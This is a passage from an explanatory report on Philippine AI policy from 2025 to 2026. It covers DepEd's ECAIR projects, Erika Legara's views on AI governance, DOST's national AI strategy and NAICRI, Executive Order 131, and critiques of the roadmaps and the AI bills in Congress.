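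The government gives some senior high school students vouchers for private schools, to relieve crowding in public ones. For PAARAL, ECAIR's researchers used open data on roads and school locations to build a network of schools, then looked for areas where students had few schools within reach or where the voucher fell well short of the fees. Bundoc told the June forum that, on average, students still had to pay PHP 20,000 themselves despite a subsidy of PHP 9,000. If those are the only two sources of money, the voucher covers less than a third of the cost, and poor families would find it hard to pay the rest.

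Angara had also hoped that AI could catch private schools claiming vouchers for nonexistent "ghost students". DepEd was investigating about a dozen schools when ECAIR opened. Fraud detection needs different data from a map of roads and fees, and PIDS did not mention fraud detection when it described PAARAL.

### ECAIR's budget and Legara's post

DepEd expected more money for ECAIR in the 2026 budget and planned to spend it on expanding projects that had already worked, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Inside DepEd's AI initiative* (2025), which gave no amount. GMA News' *DepEd allocates P100M for AI center* reported that Angara had separately announced PHP 100 million for an "AI center" to train students, and that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was helping to review its curriculum for free. The PHP 100 million is not good evidence of ECAIR's budget, because GMA News did not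 connect the two centers and DepEd expected to complete the new one in the first half of 2026, a year after ECAIR opened.

Legara was still ECAIR's managing director in late April 2026, when she said at National Innovation Day that the main challenge was linking DepEd's fragmented data systems (Daily Tribune, 2026). She had made a similar complaint about data sharing to Asian Scientist four years earlier, but this time the data belonged to a single department. The Asian Institute of Management's *Erika Legara* page lists her as an associate professor on work leave.

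### NAIS-PH, the science department's strategy

Three months after ECAIR's launch, Marcos approved a national AI plan from DOST, not DTI. He had asked DOST in March 2025 to lead a think tank on AI, according to the Presidential Communications Office's *PBBM*. DOST then wrote the National AI Strategy for the Philippines (NAIS-PH) after consulting experts, companies, universities and other agencies. Science secretary Renato Solidum presented the proposal on 30 April. Marcos approved it on 20 May, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. approves national AI strategy*.

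In its report on Solidum's speech, DOST (2025) named five strategies:

1. Infrastructure, above all computing power. DOST wants 26 times as much high-performance computing by 2028, with a national center and regional sites.
2. Workforce, including short online courses. DOST would encourage trainees to have a plan for using AI at work before they enroll, because many people drop out of such courses.
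3. Innovation, meaning research and development.
4. Ethics and policy, which the president's office later called "data governance and policy".
5. Deployment, or getting AI into use. A matchmaking "AI Hub" would connect industries in the regions with suitable tools.

All five run in phases from 2024 to 2028. DOST proposed the plan in 2025 but was probably counting work already under way, since it had financed over 100 AI projects between 2018 and 2024. DOST said it was looking to invest more than PHP 9.9 billion in AI-related projects. That is about 140 times the PHP 70 million that CAIR started with, though DOST's figure covers many projects and possibly many years.

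NAIS-PH and NAISR 2.0 are easy to confuse, because their names are nearly the same and both cover infrastructure, skills, research and ethics.

| | NAISR 2.0 | NAIS-PH |
|---|---|---|
| Lead department | DTI | DOST |
| Date | Launched on 3 July 2024 | Approved on 20 May 2025 |
| Structure | Seven imperatives, 30 tasks | Five strategies, in phases to 2028 |
| Emphasis | Industrial growth and competitiveness | Government and communities as well as industry |
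| DTI's role | Leads the plan | Turns research into products |
| Research center | CAIR, now at DepEd | NAICRI, under DOST |

When the president's office announced NAIS-PH, it did not mention NAISR 2.0 or say whether the new strategy replaced it. In October 2025, Solidum treated the two as coexisting, saying that DOST and DTI had both developed AI roadmaps, according to woman.ph's *DOST Eyes Artificial Intelligence-Powered Philippines By 2028*. In practice, NAIS-PH moved the lead from DTI to DOST. DepEd shares responsibility for training people with the Commission on Higher Education, while the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) leads on infrastructure.

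Neither DOST nor the president's office named Legara in connection with NAIS-PH. DOST may have consulted her, since it lists DepEd among the agencies carrying out the plan, but there is no public evidence that she helped write it.

### A strategy without a law

Marcos's approval gave NAIS-PH political backing but not the force of law. In *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, Bayongan, Huesca and Tupaz (2026) reported that by mid-2026 no executive order or statute had put any institution in charge of developing and regulating AI. The three are fellows and scholars of AI Safety Diliman, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They counted at least 50 AI bills and resolutions in Congress and argued that coordination between agencies was more urgent than one large AI law. DOST can assign roles to other departments, but without a law or a presidential order it has little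 means of enforcing them.

Meanwhile the Department of Economy, Planning and Development (formerly NEDA) was preparing an AI governance framework. *Government targets AI governance framework in 2 months* (Desiderio, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the department expected to finish within two months. In September the framework still needed Marcos's final approval, though the department's head, Arsenio Balisacan, said it was "already done, more or less". According to the Inquirer's *AI governance framework coming*, the framework, not NAIS-PH, is to be the government's formal policy on AI, while DOST and DICT continue their programs.

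According to Baker McKenzie's *Philippines launches responsible AI governance framework* (2026), DICT and the Civil Service Commission issued a joint circular on 9 June 2026 that sets accountability and data protection rules for government offices' use of AI and also affects companies that sell AI to the state. The circular is separate from Balisacan's framework, although the law firm's title also calls it a framework.

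### NAICRI and the center proposed in 2021

On 26 February 2026, DOST launched the National AI Center for Research and Innovation (NAICRI) at the Manila Hotel. According to DOST-ASTI's *Launch of the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation* (2026), NAICRI coordinates national research priorities and standards, provides shared computing and storage, and runs AI platforms that agencies and other partners can adapt.

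Much of this resembles N-CAIR, which Lopez had described as a shared hub for research, according to the Senate of the Philippines' *Gatchalian lauds proposed AI research center* (2021). The two centers' priority areas are also much the same, but DOST did not name smart manufacturing among NAICRI's.

The larger difference is that NAICRI is a government body that brings together systems DOST already had, while N-CAIR was to be a new center led by companies and supported by consulting. One of those systems is COARE, a computing facility that has been free for students and researchers since 2014, seven years before DTI proposed a low-cost "research cloud" for academics. Another is a weather forecasting system that cut forecast computing time from three hours to 15 minutes, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DOST activates NAICRI to anchor PH national AI strategy* (2026). Because NAICRI started with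 working systems, it avoided the wait for a building and computers that had delayed CAIR.

Solidum said at the launch that the country's AI efforts had been "opportunistic, rather than orchestrated", and that no institution had existed to align them. DTI had opened CAIR only twenty months before, partly to connect government, companies and universities, so his remarks implicitly criticized the earlier plan. DOST wants NAICRI to last "beyond political cycles", as Lopez had wanted for N-CAIR. But a center not established by law could be transferred to another department, as CAIR was.

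### Legara on pupils' reliance on AI

Legara spoke at a press conference at the NAICRI launch, soon after DepEd issued an order on bringing AI into the school curriculum. When the discussion turned to pupils who depend too much on AI, she called this a global problem and said that schools should respond by teaching integrity and the value of learning, according to GMA News' *Focus on fundamentals, values to stop over-reliance on AI* (2026). "This is not about policing," she said, adding that policing is hard anyway. She said children needed to realize the importance of learning and of "not outsourcing it".

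Angara had put more weight on detection. In April 2025 he said that teachers should be able to tell whether ChatGPT had written an assignment, and that pupils should cite their sources properly. Legara's doubts about policing are reasonable, since a teacher who guesses wrong may punish an honest pupil. But an appeal to values does not give the teacher a way to grade a suspicious essay, and a pupil who believes in learning may still have ChatGPT write an essay the night before a deadline. Having pupils write under supervision in class or answer questions about their work would help with both problems, although it takes up teachers' time.

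She also said that AI in schools requires electricity, internet access and laptops, which many rural schools lack, and that the whole government was working on these gaps. She said NAICRI gave agencies that had collaborated "on paper" a place to meet, and she was excited that the country had "one vision, one direction" for AI.

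## Legara's case for AI governance and the critics of the roadmaps, 2025–2026

On 11 June 2025, Legara spoke about AI governance at a forum of the Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS) and the University of the Philippines. According to PIDS, she said that without governance, AI exposes people to "very real harm" through discrimination, misinformation and exclusion, and trust can collapse. By governance she meant clear policies, people responsible for carrying them out, and enforcement.

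*Back to basics (conclusion)* (Calma, 2025) describes an example of discrimination that Legara gave in a webinar for company directors. In it, a model penalizes people from Leyte because the province has a history of typhoons, which in effect punishes them twice. A bank's credit model, for instance, could learn that borrowers there miss more payments after storms, and then refuse them loans to rebuild. The pattern may be real, so testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem. Somebody at the bank has to decide whether storm victims should bear the cost or all customers should share it. This fits Legara's remark at the forum, quoted by Angelo in *‘AI SANS RULES IS HARMFUL’*, that "most of it is a people problem".

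A bank could also adopt a principle of fairness without changing the model. Legara said that "governance begins where principles leave off" and that without enforcement "it is all academic". She wanted organizations to apply controls to a system from its design to its retirement.

She added that controls should be "proportionate to risk" and should not stall useful work. In *A board's expectations on AI strategy and governance*, Legara (2026) explained how a company could apply this. Ordinary IT policies are enough for AI that checks spelling or transcribes meetings. "Material" systems, which influence decisions such as who gets a loan or a job, need stronger controls and the board's attention. The distinction is sensible, but managers have a reason to call a system low-risk if the label spares them work. As a safeguard, Legara wrote that the board should know how management decides which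 systems are material.

### ECAIR's three levels of review

Legara described how ECAIR reviews its own AI systems:

1. Developers and data scientists check every day that the work complies with the rules.
2. Teams responsible for risk and documentation review it again.
3. An AI Governance Council provides strategic oversight, particularly of high-risk projects.

A hypothetical review of SIGLA, the tool that estimates kindergarten pupils' height and weight from a photo, can illustrate the process. ECAIR is not known to have carried out such a review. The data scientists would check that parents had agreed to the photos, that the files were secure and that the estimates matched measurements taken by hand. The risk team would look for groups of children for whom the errors were larger, and write down what a teacher should do when a result looked wrong. Because SIGLA uses young children's photos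 and health data, it would probably count as high-risk and go to the council. The council would then decide whether the tool was accurate enough to extend from ten schools to 100. It would have to weigh the risk that a malnourished child whom the software misses gets no help against the worry and second measurement that a false alarm would cause a family.

Rafaelita Aldaba, the former trade undersecretary and by then a senior adviser to ECAIR, told the forum that ECAIR's school projects were "not just experiments", which makes the quality of the review more important. But neither PIDS nor Angelo reported who sits on the council, whether any members come from outside the government, or whether it has ever stopped a project.

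### Legara on binding law

The forum's organizers called for "enforceable AI regulations", but PIDS did not attribute this call to Legara. Angelo wrote that she wanted "enforceable, multi-layered governance", but this is his paraphrase and could refer only to rules inside an organization. One speaker, Eugene Rex Jalao of UP's AI program, warned that "too much regulation will stifle innovation" and preferred ethical frameworks and continuous checks for bias.

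Legara has come closest to a position on AI law in a later BusinessWorld column, *What boards should demand from AI*. She argued that companies are already moral agents with duties to the people they affect, so waiting for special AI legislation is "neither necessary nor sufficient for responsible governance". She expected regulation to tighten and advised boards to prepare for it, and she was not arguing against a law. But she does not appear to have publicly supported or opposed any particular bill.

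Her argument is a good answer to a director who wants to act responsibly and is waiting for instructions, but it helps less with a company that does not want to act responsibly. In the same column, Legara compares checks on AI to the financial audit, which became credible only after decades of standard-setting and "hard lessons from corporate failures". But most countries legally require large companies to publish audited accounts, so the comparison supports binding rules better than reliance on companies' goodwill.

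### The regulatory gap

A few weeks before the May 2025 elections, Jose Miguelito Enriquez, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, criticized the government for promoting AI without regulating it. In Fulcrum's *Philippine AI Governance*, he counted at least six AI bills in the House of Representatives, all still in committee. The elections commission had banned deepfakes made for campaign disinformation, and the ICT department (DICT) was preparing a similar directive. Enriquez thought that if agencies kept making rules without a law or presidential order behind them, their mandates would overlap and cause confusion. He also feared investors would choose countries with clearer rules. He noted that DTI's 2021 roadmap had also warned that regulatory uncertainty could hold back the industry.

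DTI could fairly reply that it cannot pass laws, and that it had proposed a governance framework and an oversight committee in NAISR 2.0. The complaint is really about Congress and the president. Marcos addressed part of it on 12 November 2026 by signing Executive Order 131, which adopted a national AI governance framework and created a National Artificial Intelligence Council that reports directly to him, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026). The framework covers ethics, standards and assurance, policy tools that vary with risk, and resources.

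The council is to coordinate and supervise the framework and the government's other AI projects, according to Europa Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026). This helps within the government, but an executive order mainly directs the executive branch, so private companies probably have few new duties until Congress or a regulator creates them.

Internal review like ECAIR's does not fill this gap. ECAIR can correct or stop its own projects, but it has no authority over a bank or another department, so the borrower from Leyte cannot appeal to it.

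It also falls short of the standard Legara set for systems that affect the public. In her column, she distinguished between risk assessment, audit and assurance, which people often confuse. A risk assessment is an organization's own study of what could go wrong. An audit is an examination by someone independent of the people responsible for the system, and assurance is the resulting formal opinion that outsiders can rely on. All three of ECAIR's levels, as Legara described them, seem to be forms of risk assessment. She recommended that boards consider outside audits for AI with serious consequences for the public, and SIGLA would be a good candidate. She also admitted that few auditors yet have the skills.

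Still, a daily check can catch a mistake long before a court or regulator hears of it, and other agencies could copy ECAIR's model. The gap is also narrower for agencies than for companies, because a joint circular has covered accountability and data protection in government offices' use of AI since June 2026.

### Low adoption and thin detail

Cesar Polvorosa Jr., an economist who teaches in Canada, was more concerned with whether the government could carry out its plans. In BusinessWorld's *AI and Philippines' economic strategic directions*, he called the roadmap strong in vision but "short in operational detail". He wrote that DTI had recognized the need for talent without specifying how much to invest in it, and that it wanted a national supercomputing network in a country with some of Asia's most expensive electricity. (Jalao told the forum that new AI servers had raised UP Diliman's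 monthly power bill from PHP 20,000 to PHP 150,000.) The 2021 roadmap supports Polvorosa's criticism, since DTI assigned its 42 tasks to agencies without setting a budget or deadline.

Polvorosa's most striking evidence is a 2025 PIDS survey in which only 14.9% of Philippine firms used AI in any form, although over 90% had access to computers and nearly 80% had internet connections. Most firms that did not use AI therefore had the basic equipment, and he concluded that organization, money and skills were holding them back. This is a problem for a plan whose first imperative is better networks. But he gave no earlier figure for comparison, so the survey can't show whether the roadmaps made any difference. The 14.9% figure also depends on what managers count as AI. Legara pointed out in her February column that ordinary office software now comes with AI features, so some firms may have been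 using AI without knowing it.

DTI largely shared this diagnosis, but its main remedy for small firms was CAIR, which it handed over to DepEd. DTI does not appear to have responded to the criticism that its plan lacked detail.

Polvorosa also complained, less fairly, that DTI had not connected AI to industrial policy or farming. DTI wrote chapters on agriculture and manufacturing in 2021, and it issued NAISR 2.0 under an industrial policy law. His criticism of the second plan's economics was stronger, since DTI launched the plan without targets for jobs or GDP.

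Economic planning secretary Arsenio Balisacan expected the new governance framework to close or at least reduce the country's readiness gap, according to the Inquirer's *Philippine AI governance framework set for rollout*. The Philippines scored 0.28 out of 1 on the OECD's 2025 index of digital government, below the average of 0.37 for the eight Southeast Asian countries in the study. Clear rules may make officials less afraid to try AI, but the government will also have to find the money for engineers and computers.

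The president's Private Sector Advisory Council (PSAC) saw a similar problem with DOST's later National AI Strategy. Esguerra reports in *PSAC proposes AI task force as PBBM pushes future-ready workforce* that the council asked for a task force to put the strategy into practice.

### Scattered mandates

In *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (June 2026), three fellows and scholars of AI Safety Diliman complained of overlapping mandates and listed six government bodies with a part in AI policy. NAISR 2.0 has the same weakness. The slides Ibañez presented in June 2025 name 14 agencies across the roadmap's seven imperatives, eight of them under a single imperative.

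In 2025, the Palace replied that Marcos had put DOST in charge of AI research and policy recommendations, according to the Presidential Communications Office's *Malacañang pushes for responsible AI use, warns vs disinformation ahead of SONA*. That did not give DOST control over other departments. The fellows suggested either choosing a lead agency or setting up a body to coordinate all the departments, and Marcos set up such a body with Executive Order 131. Palace press officer Claire Castro said he wanted "a unified direction and clear governance" for AI, as translated by Docot (2026) in *Castro*.

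The executive secretary, who runs the president's office, chairs the new council, so it should have more influence than any one department. The planning secretary is vice chair, but DOST leads NAIS-PH, so the two departments could still pursue different priorities. Polvorosa had wanted a central authority that could coordinate budgets as well as standards. Neither Newsbytes.PH nor Europa Press reported that the council controls any money.

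DTI deserves some credit for recommending an AI Council in 2021, five and a half years before Marcos created one. DTI's proposed council would have included companies and academics, while Newsbytes.PH describes the new one as an inter-agency body.

None of these critics names Legara. The AI Safety Diliman fellows mention CAIR and ECAIR, but only to explain which department runs the center.

### Jobs and rights

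No trade union or human rights group appears to have published a detailed criticism of either roadmap. Media advocates who feared that an anti-disinformation bill would threaten free speech urged Congress to write a comprehensive AI framework instead, with safeguards on privacy, discrimination and labor, according to Eco-Business' *Philippine anti-online disinformation bill feared to threaten freedom of speech*. Academic speakers at a PIDS conference in September 2025 warned that AI could widen the digital divide unless the government quickly improved data systems, internet access and safeguards, according to PIDS's *Experts warn AI may deepen PH digital divide without urgent reforms*. DTI had set nearly the same goals in 2021, so the speakers were in effect criticizing the pace of progress.

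The critics who wrote about jobs were researchers and lawyers. Enriquez cited an estimate that AI could eliminate up to 300,000 outsourcing jobs, which he put at 15% of the industry. (It would be nearly 19% of the 1.6 million workers that Polvorosa gives.) The Inquirer's *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* (2026), by Yanro Ferrer and Edsel Tupaz, cites an International Labour Organization figure that 89% of outsourcing jobs face a high risk of automation. The two figures aren't comparable, because a job is at high risk if software could do much of the work, even though the employer may keep the worker and change the tasks.

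DTI's answer in both roadmaps was retraining. It had also asked CAIR to study how AI would affect employment, but none of the seven projects ECAIR presented in June 2025 addresses this. DOLE, the labor department, would be well suited to such research, and DTI had already given it a role in NAISR 2.0.

### The case against copying the EU

Ferrer and Tupaz, both fellows of AI Safety Diliman, accept that the Philippines needs rules but think Congress is writing the wrong ones. (Tupaz also co-wrote the piece on scattered mandates, and Ferrer drafts bills for a member of the House.) They say most House bills follow the European Union's AI Act. Such bills sort AI systems by risk, put duties mainly on the companies that develop them, and set special rules for models whose training takes more than about 10²⁵ calculations.

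They object that the Philippines mostly uses AI from abroad. The EU has its own developers and a market that foreign companies do not want to lose, while a Philippine regulator may have no practical way to punish a developer in Shanghai. They give the example of a lending company that builds its own credit model, supplies it to partner banks and also uses it on Filipino borrowers. This company would be hard to classify under a law that gives separate duties to "providers" and "deployers".

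They would base a company's duties on what it does. A company that scores borrowers would have to disclose this, and a company that supplies a model to a bank would have to get the model through an audit. Borrowers who are refused would have a right to an explanation. Existing regulators would enforce the rules in their own fields, with the central bank covering loans and DOLE covering software that manages workers.

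This would help the borrower from Leyte more than a rule for giant models would. But the example also weakens the claim that the country has no AI industry to regulate, since the lender develops its own model. The EU's law also has duties for deployers, as Ferrer and Tupaz acknowledge, so Congress could borrow those and leave out the rest. Ferrer and Tupaz say the work could start with an executive order, but regulators would probably need new legislation for anything outside their present powers.

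### The bills in Congress

The main proposals among the 50 or more AI bills and resolutions in Congress differ in who would be in charge and how much they would restrict:

- **House Bill 13** would create a Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence and penalize certain uses of AI, according to Policy Observatory's *HB-00013* (2025).
- **House Bill 57** would establish a national AI code and a bureau for AI within DICT, according to Policy Observatory's *HB-00057* (2025).
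- **House Bills 2827 and 3195** list five rights that every Filipino should have in relation to AI, according to Ferrer and Tupaz (2026), in *From principles to practice*.
- **The Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act** has more provisions for building AI than for restricting it, according to Philstar.com's *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026). The government would pay for computing access for Filipino researchers and promote AI in schools and small businesses.

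Ferrer and Tupaz dismissed the council in several of the bills as merely advisory. This objection is weaker against House Bill 13, because courts could impose the bill's penalties even if the council only gave advice.

The development and regulation act comes closest to DTI's 2021 proposals for cheap computing for academics and help for small firms. About 60 people from government, business, universities and civil society attended House deliberations on the bill on 13 July 2026. Congress does not appear to have passed this or any other comprehensive AI bill by early December.
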